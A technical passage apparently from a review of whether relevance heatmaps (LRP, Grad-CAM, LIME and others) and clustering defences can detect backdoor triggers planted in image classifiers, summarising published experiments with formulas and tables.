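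Comparing the two maps can therefore help test whether the sticker caused the error. If it did, the sticker should have much more relevance for the target class, "80", than for the true class, "50". The comparison needs a rule that responds to the class, such as LRP-0 or a suitable composite. The positive-only rule produces nearly equal maps for any image, so comparing them would not show whether the sticker was responsible.

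Comparison with a clean network of the same design helps to rule out a sticker that is merely conspicuous, but it also needs a rule that responds to the class. An attacker who edits a finished model could link the sticker to "80" in the last layer alone and leave every earlier layer unchanged. The positive-only maps of the clean and backdoored networks would then be almost identical, even though only the backdoored one classifies the sign as 80. Covering the sticker and running both networks again would expose the difference.

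## Experiments with planted triggers

Researchers can test directly whether a map shows a trigger by planting one themselves. They poison a training set, train a network until the backdoor works, and compute a map for a triggered image. This is audit situation A, except that the researchers know which pixels the trigger covers, so they can score how well the map highlights them. Maps of ordinary photographs can't be scored this way, because nobody knows for certain which parts of a photograph a network relies on.

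Few of these experiments have included LRP, so some of the evidence must come from related methods. Gradient times input gives the same maps as LRP-0 in ReLU networks, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative terms much as LRP's positive-only rule does.

### Overlap and recovery

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 ImageNet models that used the VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures. Half of the models had one target class and a grey square as the trigger, with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes each and small triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape.

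They tested seven methods, but not LRP, on 100 triggered images that the network misclassified. The methods were the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and feature ablation, which divides the image into a fixed grid and changes one cell at a time.

A heatmap has no clear outline, so they turned each map into a rectangle. They smoothed the map, ran an edge detector over it and drew the smallest box that contained all the edges. If $B$ is the box around the real trigger and $B'$ the box from the map, the overlap score (intersection over union) is

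$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|}.$$

A 42 × 42 box that lies entirely inside a 60 × 60 trigger scores 0.49. The recovery rate is how often the network returned to predicting the true label after everything inside $B'$ was replaced with the original image's pixels.

The table gives averages over the six single-target models for each trigger size. The triggers cover 0.8%, 3.2% and 7.2% of a 224 × 224 image, the usual input size for these networks.

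| Method | Overlap, 20 px | Overlap, 40 px | Overlap, 60 px | Recovery, 20 px | Recovery, 40 px | Recovery, 60 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
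| Feature ablation | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

No method's average overlap exceeds 0.56 at any trigger size. Recovery is better, especially for the smallest trigger, where replacing the region LIME highlighted with the original pixels restored the true label 94% of the time. An auditor doesn't have the original image, but could cover the highlighted region and check whether the classifier still predicts "80".

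Most methods recovered fewer images as the trigger grew. If a map marks only part of a trigger, the rest can still activate the backdoor. On VGG-16, the gradient maps marked only the edges of large triggers. In one AlexNet example, the box covered almost the whole trigger, but the few remaining pixels still caused the misclassification.

The two scores can also differ widely. For the 20-pixel corner trigger on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an overlap of 0.16 and a recovery rate of 100%. Its map has 7 × 7 cells of 32 × 32 pixels each, which is too coarse to outline a 20-pixel square. The box was far too large, so replacing its contents removed the trigger along with many other pixels. A box around the entire image would also have a near-perfect recovery rate, but it would not help an auditor locate the trigger.

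As Lin and colleagues conclude, one method, LIME, can uncover the entire trigger region. It does so for some images, but the average overlaps show that this isn't typical. On the models with differently shaped triggers, LIME's overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18, although its recovery rate was usually close to 100%. If the trigger lay fully inside the box, the box was about six to eight times as large as the trigger.

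The box also makes the overlap score very sensitive to noise. Suppose a map marks a 20 × 20 pixel trigger perfectly but has one stray speck that stretches the box to 100 × 100 pixels. The overlap drops from 1 to 0.04, although a person would have no trouble finding the trigger. LRP-0 maps are noisy, so they could easily score badly for this reason.

The trigger's position affects how well methods that use fixed regions can locate it. Occlusion's average overlap for the 60-pixel trigger was 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner and 0.15 when it was placed at random. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the predefined regions that occlusion and feature ablation use, which can fit a corner trigger better than one that spans several regions. The random-position results are the better guide for an auditor, who can't line up the regions with an unknown trigger.

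Taking the map from a middle layer partly makes up for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. *Explainability Matters* (2021) tested Grad-CAM on a backdoored network for chest X-rays. In the last convolutional layer, the map moved from the middle of the lungs towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. Maps from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely, probably because earlier layers detect features like small pixel patterns. Comparing the map with one from a clean image also helped, since the middle-layer maps of clean images had some bright spots too.

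### LRP against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues ran the most direct test of LRP on triggers. They planted the four patch triggers described earlier, including a smiley and a green star, in both a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. Each patch measured 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. They blurred its border so that the network couldn't simply learn to associate sharp edges with the target class.

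They then computed maps for 100 triggered images with 16 explanation methods, including LRP, from Captum, a PyTorch library. Each map had values between −1 and 1, and they scored it by its Pearson correlation with the correct answer, a mask with the value 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. As a baseline, they scored the output of a plain edge detector the same way.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, a filter that has no access to the network. The gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and sampled Shapley values beat it only slightly on average. LRP isn't in either group, which implies that it did no better than the edge detector on average. The same goes for gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation.

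This result counts against LRP, but it's unclear which version. Casper and colleagues used the methods "off the shelf" and don't name an LRP rule. According to Captum's *LRP* documentation, the library applies a default rule for each layer type if the user doesn't choose one, but the page doesn't name the defaults. If they amounted to the epsilon rule with a tiny $\varepsilon$ throughout, the LRP maps would have been close to gradient times input, which also failed to beat the edge detector. The result would then be weak evidence about the gamma rule or a composite.

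They also don't say which class score the maps explained, or whether they kept only images on which the backdoor worked. If the trigger failed on an image, there is no reason to expect its pixels to stand out. The mask is also a problem for the two patches that work only on one class of image. For the green star, a correct map should highlight the wallet too, but relevance on the wallet counts as an error under the mask.

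### How the choice of score changes the ranking

A correlation with a mask can be low even when the map is quite helpful. The 64 × 64 patch covers 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, a share of $p = 0.082$. Suppose that a map marks a fraction $q$ of the patch's pixels, all equally strongly, and nothing outside the patch. Its correlation with the mask is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}}.$$

With $q = 0.1$, the correlation is 0.30, even though all the relevance is on the patch. If the marked pixels are scattered across the patch, a person can easily see where it is. Marking half of the patch's pixels would raise the correlation only to 0.69.

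The next table gives five scores for this sparse map and for a broad one that fills a 128 × 128 square centred on the patch. The top-pixel score is the share of the patch's pixels that are among the 4,096 highest-ranked, with ties broken at random.

| Score | Sparse map | Broad map |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the mask | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Share of relevance on the patch | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Overlap of the marked pixels with the patch | 0.10 | 0.25 |
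| Overlap of the boxes | About 1 | 0.25 |
| Top-pixel score | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The sparse map does better on two of the scores and the broad map on three. Occlusion produces broad, filled maps because it covers whole squares at a time, while methods that pass a signal back to single pixels tend to produce grainy ones. Occlusion's lead in Casper and colleagues' test may therefore be partly due to the correlation score. But the score can't fully explain LRP's poor result, because an edge detector also draws thin lines, and draws them all over the image.

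The signs of a map's values affect its correlation with the mask as much as sparseness does. A map that is zero outside the patch, +1 on half of the patch's pixels and −1 on the other half has zero correlation with the mask, but the correlation is 1 if we drop the signs. Casper and colleagues used signed values, so a method that mixes signs within the patch would have scored badly even if it highlighted nothing outside it.

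This may be one reason the gradient did better than gradient times input. Simonyan and colleagues' original gradient map drops the sign, and if Captum's version does too, it had an advantage over signed methods. For LRP, the effect depends on the rule, because LRP-0 maps contain both positive and negative values, unlike positive-only maps.

Even the mask is only an approximate ground truth. It shows where the researchers put the trigger, but the network may respond to only part of it, such as the smiley's eyes or the outline of a grey square. Lin and colleagues found that a fragment is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. A map that marks only such a fragment isn't wrong, but most of these scores would count the rest of the trigger as missed.

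### Faint and invisible triggers

The triggers so far were easy to see. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, varied the visibility. Their benchmark, BackX, uses ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet. One kind of trigger is a watermark mixed into part of the image. Where the watermark has the value $v$ and the image the value $x$, the new pixel is

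$$\tilde{x} = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)x,$$

so $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a faint overlay and $\alpha = 1$ replaces the pixels altogether. For the other kind, a separate network generates a different, invisible pattern for each image.

The comparison covered nine methods. Seven were the gradient, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and three variants of integrated gradients. The other two were SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and FullGrad, which takes the network's bias terms into account as well as the gradient.

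Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the pixels with the highest values on the map. When the number of selected pixels equals the number in the trigger, trigger recall is the same as the top-pixel score in the table above. In another test, the selected pixels were replaced with those of the clean image to measure how often the network still gave the target class.

Surprisingly, the methods didn't locate more visible triggers any better than faint ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a clear trigger with little fine adjustment of its weights. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the attack success rates. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the trigger succeeded on more than 99% of images from CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, so the networks depended on a faint watermark about as much as on a clear one.

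A simplified calculation points the same way. Suppose that the trigger raises a single pixel by $\alpha$ and that the network needs $m$ extra points of score to switch to the target class. Training then has to produce a weight of about $m/\alpha$. The trigger's contribution is

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{m}{\alpha} = m,$$

which doesn't depend on the visibility. LRP-0 divides the score according to contributions, so in this model a faint trigger gets as much relevance as a clear one. The gradient, $m/\alpha$, is even larger for faint triggers. Real networks aren't linear, but the calculation shows why a trigger that people can hardly see may still be bright on a heatmap.

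Varying the share of poisoned training images from 0.1% to 10% also had little effect on trigger recall. Heatmaps may therefore still reveal the trigger when an attacker poisons fewer images or uses a fainter pattern.

Integrated gradients and its variants did best on the traffic signs, and the gradient and its variants did best on CIFAR-10. Both groups generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad.

For the invisible triggers, Yang and colleagues report how well replacing pixels disables the backdoor, not where the maps point. The more detailed maps scored very well, but this test can be too easy. They left out ImageNet because replacing randomly chosen pixels was already enough to stop the attack. A good score for an invisible trigger may therefore reflect how fragile the trigger is as well as how good the map is.

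Yang and colleagues also checked how much the results depend on choices that papers often don't report. Dropping the signs always improved results for the gradient and its variants. It mattered less for integrated gradients, particularly on darker images, and hardly at all for Grad-CAM. Explaining the class score rather than the probability gave better localisation for the gradient and integrated gradients, while Grad-CAM did better with probabilities. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

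Handling signs in the way that suits each group of methods makes the comparison fairer than applying a single rule to all. But an auditor who drops the signs can no longer see which regions count against the target class. Scoring the positive values and the absolute values separately would show whether a method finds the trigger only when its signs are ignored.

### The reason for leaving out LRP

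Yang and colleagues left LRP and DeepLIFT out of BackX because, they say, these methods fail basic axioms such as implementation invariance and completeness. Completeness means that the map's values add up to the image's score, or to the difference between that score and a baseline image's score.

The completeness objection is weak because LRP has its own version of completeness, called conservation. Biases and the epsilon term change the total relevance that reaches the pixels, but one can calculate the change for any image.

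The objection about implementation invariance is right for the gamma and positive-only rules, but not for LRP-0 in ReLU networks.

However, Yang and colleagues didn't hold the other methods to the same standard. They tested the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, although they say only FullGrad and the integrated-gradients group satisfy completeness. Grad-CAM also lacks implementation invariance, because it uses the activations of one hidden layer, and two networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers.

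| Method | Adds up to the score or a score difference | Same map for equivalent networks | Tested in BackX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, up to numerical error | Yes | Yes |
| LRP-0 in a ReLU network | Yes, apart from biases | Yes | No |
| Gamma and positive-only rules | Yes, apart from biases | No | No |

By these two criteria, LRP-0 belongs in the benchmark more than Grad-CAM does. A method that breaks an axiom is also worth testing, since we can't infer from the axiom how often the problem would hide a real trigger. BackX leaves LRP out, so it provides no evidence for or against the method.

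### LRP on a test without backdoors

LRP's best results against a known answer come from a test without a backdoor. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. A network receives a picture and a question, such as what the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For the paper's simple questions, the answer depends on a single object, so a good heatmap should highlight only that object.

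The objects are about as small as some of the triggers above. The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, or 2.6%, and the average small target covers 1.2%. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the scores below are for correct answers only. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of relevance on the target object. Relevance rank accuracy is the top-pixel score defined earlier, computed for the object instead of the trigger.

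| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive-only with the $z^B$ rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| LRP, positive-only in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

A map that spread its relevance evenly would have an average mass accuracy of about 0.03, so LRP did very well. Grad-CAM did poorly because the last convolutional layer has only 7 × 7 locations, and each covers about 330 pixels, more than a typical small object.

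The choice of LRP rule strongly affected the results. A composite with the epsilon rule in the last three layers matched the best set-up or did slightly worse. Using the epsilon rule in all the fully connected layers was consistently worse, and using it in every layer worked very poorly. If Captum's defaults gave Casper and colleagues something like that last set-up, LRP's weak results on triggers are unsurprising.

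Whether the positive-only rule would also be best for triggers is doubtful, because in this task the question enters the network together with the picture and changes the activations in the later layers. A question about the cyan sphere and one about a red cube therefore produce different activations, and even a class-insensitive rule can follow them to the right object. For the question about the sphere, a map for the answer "rubber" would probably highlight the same object as a map for "metal".

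A traffic-sign classifier takes no question as input, so its activations are the same whether the auditor asks about "50" or "80", and only the class score at the top differs. Arras and colleagues present their results as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' criticism. They suggest that relevance may lose its dependence on the upper layers only in networks much deeper than their own 12-layer one, but Sixt and colleagues found this loss in a six-layer network. Good localisation on this task is compatible with that finding because the maps can be correct without depending on the class.

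The scores are also somewhat optimistic. Arras and colleagues, who worked at the institute that co-developed LRP, tried several versions of each method on the benchmark and reported the one that scored best. They explained this openly and treated every method the same way, but an auditor has no ground truth to tune with. The choice of version can change the score substantially. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with an average-colour baseline and 0.27 with the usual black one.

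They also had to combine the values for red, green and blue into one number per pixel, and tried ten ways of doing it. Squaring the values and adding them up worked best for mass accuracy, but squaring alone can raise the score. If an object has 10 pixels with a relevance of 4 each and the background has 90 pixels with a relevance of 1 each, the object has 31% of the relevance before squaring and 64% after. The 0.85 is therefore not the share of the class score that LRP assigned to the object. Squaring also removes the distinction between positive and negative relevance.

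Integrated gradients needed at least 300 steps per image, and up to 30,000, to come within 1% of the correct total. Yang and colleagues used 50 steps. The number needed depends on the network, but this difference suggests that the methods they preferred to LRP may also satisfy completeness only approximately.

The examples with wrong answers are the closest match to audit situation A. Asked for the colour of a yellow ball, the network answered "brown". None of the methods assigned noticeable relevance to the ball, and the network seems to have used a brown cylinder instead. Here the maps reveal the cause of the error, which is what an auditor wants. In another example the network called a red ball brown, although the maps suggest that it had located the right ball. So a map can show which region led to an error without showing what went wrong there.

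### Gaps in the evidence

No one seems to have carefully compared LRP rules on triggers yet. A limited search, which didn't focus on vision transformers or on work from 2025 and 2026, found no experiment that compared several LRP rules and only one, by Casper and colleagues, that scored LRP maps against the location of a planted trigger. Standard tools also offer little help with comparing rules. For example, *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, offers Grad-CAM and Shapley values to show pixel contributions.

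A useful study would need no new models or scores. It could compare LRP-0, the positive-only rule, the gamma rule and a composite on a network with known patch triggers, computing relevance for both the target class and the true class. It would need to report signed and unsigned scores and run the same images through a clean network. CLEVR-XAI suggests that the positive-only rule would put a lot of relevance on the trigger, and the experiments on class insensitivity suggest that it would do so for both classes.

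All three trigger studies also score only images that carry a trigger. They measure how well a map covers a known trigger, but not how often the map of an ordinary mistake has a bright, compact spot that looks like one. An auditor in situation A has to tell these cases apart, and an overlap of 0.5 is less useful for that the more often ordinary mistakes produce such spots.

The researchers also knew what the trigger looked like and had a mask to compare the relevance map with. A person without this information who sees a few bright dots near the edge of a sign has to decide whether they are part of a trigger, and a localisation score doesn't measure how well people make that judgement.

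The attackers in these experiments tried only to make the backdoor work, not to influence the maps. Lin and colleagues note that it is possible to build models whose saliency maps highlight irrelevant regions, so a clean-looking map from an untrusted model is weaker evidence than these tests suggest.

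## Comparing heatmaps across a whole dataset

A single heatmap with a bright spot near the edge of a sign is hard to interpret. If the heatmaps of 200 images labelled 80 km/h have the same spot and the rest don't, the spot is much more likely to be a trigger. Comparing many heatmaps therefore suits audit situation B, in which some training images carry a trigger but the auditor doesn't know which. Images that a network classifies by the same shortcut should have similar heatmaps, so a clustering algorithm can group them without anyone describing the shortcut in advance.

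### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) for this purpose. It works on one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the rest.
3. Group the maps by spectral clustering.
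4. Use the gaps between successive eigenvalues to find out how many well-separated groups there are.
5. Inspect the images and maps in each group.

Spectral clustering starts from a matrix $A$ that contains the similarity of every pair of maps. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the normalised graph Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}.$$

The number of groups equals the number of eigenvalues of $L$ close to zero. For example, if four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. The large gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. If all four maps are equally similar, the eigenvalues are 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, which indicates one group.

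Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector classifier trained on the 9,963 photographs of Pascal VOC 2007. Fisher vector classifiers are an older kind of image classifier and aren't deep networks. The heatmaps for "horse" fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings. The other two highlighted a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. Cutting it out weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

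The researchers could already see the tag on individual maps, but SpRAy also found something they had missed. They had inspected a deep network's maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing anything odd about aeroplanes. SpRAy then revealed a group of aeroplane images in which the network relied on the padding, the filler that makes a photograph square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

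The source tag probably formed two groups because it appears in different places in portrait and landscape photographs. SpRAy compares maps position by position, so a sticker placed differently in each image might not form a group.

### Spurious features in ImageNet

Inspecting eigenvalues by hand is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore added a score that ranks classes by how cleanly their maps separate into groups. It compares the spread between the groups' averages with the spread within the groups. They computed the maps with the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and the $z^B$ rule at the pixels.

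The researchers first tested SpRAy on MNIST digits. They coloured 20% of the images of one digit, trained a network, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. For six of the digits, SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images from the white ones. It gave no sign of the colour for the digit 8, although the network trained on coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. SpRAy can therefore miss a feature that the network uses.

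On ImageNet, they checked by hand the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a spurious feature. In the other two sets, the score predicted spurious features little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-ranked classes had them. A high score is therefore a reason for an auditor to inspect a class, but a low score doesn't show that the class is clean.

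The features Anders and colleagues found included a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters on cartons, mannequin heads in pictures of stoles and a grey border around mountain bikes. Somebody still has to judge which groups are suspicious. For "swimming trunks", for example, the two most distinct of 32 groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks, while the third contained men's upper bodies, which shouldn't count as evidence for the class. These groups separated best when they clustered the relevance in a middle layer instead of the relevance of the pixels.

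### Testing whether the feature mattered

A watermark that is bright on a whole group of heatmaps might still have little effect on the network's answers. Anders and colleagues tested this by adding the feature to every validation image and measuring accuracy. They also developed two ways to remove a feature's influence.

One of them, A-ClArC, continues the training with the feature added to images of other classes, so that the feature no longer predicts a single class. Some of the networks trained on coloured digits were only 10% accurate when every test image had the colour. After the extra training, all the networks were nearly as accurate on these images as on normal test images, about 99%.

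The results on ImageNet were mixed. A jigsaw pattern made accuracy collapse, and A-ClArC restored it to about 50%. A-ClArC also clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons. But the garbage-truck watermark barely affected the network, with or without A-ClArC, even though it was bright on the heatmaps. Perhaps the watermark only adds to a score that is already high when there is a truck in the picture.

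An auditor who finds a suspicious group of heatmaps can cut out the image region they highlight, paste it onto clean images of other classes, and count how many the network now assigns to the suspected target class. This would distinguish a working backdoor trigger from a feature like the garbage-truck watermark, because the network associates a trigger much more strongly with its class, so pasting it should change far more predictions.

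The other method, P-ClArC, needs no retraining. It estimates a direction $v$, of length 1, that separates the activations of images with the feature from those without it. It then moves every activation vector $a$ to the same position along that direction:

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

Here $z$ is the average activation of images without the feature. In one middle layer, adding the direction for mannequin heads to all images lowered the average normalised score of the true class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC returned the scores to 0.87 and 0.11. This recovery is almost automatic because the test adds and removes the same direction. Anders and colleagues therefore also used LRP to check whether the direction corresponded to mannequin heads, and it mostly did.

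### What the network recognised

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), from Achtibat and colleagues, splits a heatmap by feature, which can help an auditor work out what the network detected in a bright corner. It sets the relevance of all but the chosen channels in a hidden layer to zero, then continues the backward pass to the pixels. To show what a channel represents, CRP collects the images in which that channel received the most relevance.

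Achtibat and colleagues used CRP on an ImageNet photograph of a safe. The LRP map highlighted a band across the middle of the image, which had a watermark on it. The most relevant channels in that band responded to white strokes, and the collected images showed that the network used them mainly for written characters. Switching these channels off one after another showed that they helped the prediction but weren't decisive.

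They then searched for classes in which one of these channels was highly relevant. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, some of them hard to see. The network also used the channel for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, so deleting it could worsen predictions that don't depend on watermarks. In a backdoor audit, a similar search could start from one poisoned image and find the others, but the watermarks in these examples were accidental, not planted as triggers.

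CRP also did better than plain heatmaps in a user study. Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a black border around an image had influenced a network's prediction. With CRP, participants were right in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of those where it hadn't. Grad-CAM came second, ahead of ordinary LRP maps, with 74.9% and 52.6%. Guessing would give 50% on both. Participants nevertheless rated the LRP and integrated-gradients maps as the clearest and CRP as the least clear. They also knew to look for the border.

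### Clustering activations instead of heatmaps

An auditor can also compare training images without heatmaps. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) compares their activations in the last hidden layer. A genuine speed-limit sign activates features of speed limits, while a stop sign with a sticker activates features of stop signs and of the sticker. The network gives both the speed-limit label but uses different features to do so, so their activations should differ.

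Activation clustering reduces each image's activations to a few numbers and divides every class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and then moves the centres until nothing changes. K-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so Chen and colleagues suggested three ways to decide whether one of them is suspicious:

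- Compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, whereas poisoned images formed a smaller cluster.
- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Their experiments suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
- Train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify those images. If most of them get a different label, they are probably poisoned.

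The retraining check tests for wrong labels, so it might miss label-consistent poisoning. A person can check a suspicious cluster by looking at a mosaic of its images. For the traffic signs, the mosaic of images labeled as speed limits plainly showed stop signs with a yellow note on them.

Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image an outlier score instead of dividing the class into clusters. Let $r_i$ be the vector of hidden-layer activations for image $i$, $\bar{r}$ the average for its class and $v$ the direction in which the class varies most. The score is

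$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the deletion often removed every poisoned image. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because the trigger was too weak compared with the ordinary variation between images.

In Anders and colleagues' only test on a backdoor, spectral signatures detected the backdoor far better than an accidental artefact. The test used activations, so it provides no evidence about LRP. They put a grey 3 × 3 patch on 10% of all CIFAR-10 images and relabelled those images as airplanes. The outlier scores ranked every poisoned image above every clean one (an AUC of 1.0). When they instead put the patch on a quarter of the genuine airplanes, the AUC was just above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The backdoor was an easy case because roughly half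 of the images labelled "airplane" carried the patch. Their network was also weak, with under 50% accuracy on clean images.

### Heatmap clustering on traffic signs

Schulth and colleagues combined the two approaches by applying two-way clustering to LRP maps of the traffic signs with the yellow-green sticker. Their network was a cut-down Inception-v3 with about one million parameters instead of 24 million. They placed the sticker at random within a 10 × 15 pixel window in the middle of the image, computed the relevance for the "80" class and kept the pixels that made up the top 99% of that relevance. They don't name the LRP rules they used.

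Comparing these maps pixel by pixel would make two stickers in different places look unrelated, so Schulth and colleagues used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which depends only on how relevance is laid out within each map. Let $C_{ii'}$ be the distance between pixels $i$ and $i'$ of one map, $C'_{jj'}$ the distance between pixels $j$ and $j'$ of the other, and $T_{ij}$ the amount of relevance moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. The method looks for the way of moving the relevance that best preserves the distances between pixels:

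$$\min_T \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big(C_{ii'} - C'_{jj'}\big)^2\, T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}$$

Suppose each map has two equally bright pixels. If they are 3 pixels apart in both maps, the result is 0, even if the pairs lie in opposite corners or at different angles. If they are 3 pixels apart in one map and 10 in the other, the result is 24.5. Because position and angle don't affect the result, the clustering can recognise a sticker anywhere in the image, but it also treats any other spot with the same shape as identical to the sticker.

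The next table compares heatmap clustering with activation clustering on the standard attack with relabelled signs. "Found" is the share of poisoned images that the method flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of clean images it flagged.

| Poisoned share of the "80" class | Heatmaps: found | Heatmaps: false alarms | Activations: found | Activations: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.9% | 0% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
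| 15% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 0% | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 0.1% | 20.7% | 40.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.1% | 0% | 46.0% |

Heatmaps did much better at 5% poisoning, where deleting the flagged images would reduce the poisoned share to about 0.5%. At 2%, the attack still succeeded every time, but both methods missed every poisoned image and flagged nearly half of the clean ones. As a baseline, clustering the raw pixels at 33% poisoning found only about half of the poisoned images, so the network's processing of the images clearly adds information.

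Heatmap clustering also did better on label-consistent attacks with a full-strength sticker. At 5% poisoning, it found 96.3% of the poisoned images, while activation clustering found 84.2%, and both methods raised almost no false alarms. Results varied with the sticker's position and the choice of images, so Schulth and colleagues repeated this attack ten times at 33% and 15%. Heatmap clustering found more than 99% of the poisoned images on average at both levels, and its accuracy varied far less between runs than that of activation clustering. The 5% results seem to come from single runs, so the gap of 70 percentage points in the table may not be typical.

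### Why both methods fail at 2%

At 2% poisoning, both methods found all the poisoned images in the label-consistent attack, but they also flagged about 45% of the clean ones, so only about one flagged image in 23 was poisoned. In both attacks, the clustering had split the clean images roughly in half and put all the poisoned images in one half or the other, which is why the results look opposite.

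K-means does this because it tries to make the clusters as compact as possible. Suppose the clean images follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ along their most variable direction. The poisoned images, a share $p$ of the class, form a tight group at distance $d$ in another direction. Separating them gives more compact clusters than halving the clean images only if

$$d > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi p}} .$$

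The distance has to exceed 1.4 standard deviations at 33% poisoning, 3.6 at 5%, and 5.6 at 2%. This calculation uses ordinary distances, so it is only a rough guide to heatmap clustering with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures similarly requires a distance that grows as $1/\sqrt{p}$. More clusters, or a method that looks for small dense groups, might therefore help at 2%, even with the same heatmaps.

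*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) relates these shares of the target class to shares of the whole training set. If the target class originally makes up a share $q$ of the dataset and the poisoned images a share $p$, the poisoned share of the class is $p/(q+p)$. With 43 equally common classes, 2% of one class is about one image in 2,100 of the whole training set. An attacker who poisons very few images can therefore get below the level at which both methods failed.

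### Faint stickers and other qualifications

Schulth and colleagues conclude that heatmap clustering consistently outperforms activation clustering, but their results for faint stickers don't fully support this. In these experiments, a third of the images in the class carried a label-consistent sticker at reduced strength, and the researchers measured the attack success rate with the sticker at full strength.

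| Sticker strength (out of 255) | Attack success rate | Heatmaps: found | Heatmaps: false alarms | Activations: found | Activations: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0% | 98.4% | 0% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 74.1% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 7.1% |
| 32 | 25.7% | 58.5% | 7.1% | 74.3% | 18.7% |

At strengths 64 and 32, using activations caught considerably more of the poisoned images, while using heatmaps gave fewer false alarms. For someone who wants to delete the poison and retrain, missed images matter more than false alarms. At strength 64, deleting every flagged image would leave the trigger on about 11% of the remaining images with heatmaps and 5% with activations. Both rates may still be too high, because a full-strength label-consistent sticker worked 84% of the time even when 2% of images carried it.

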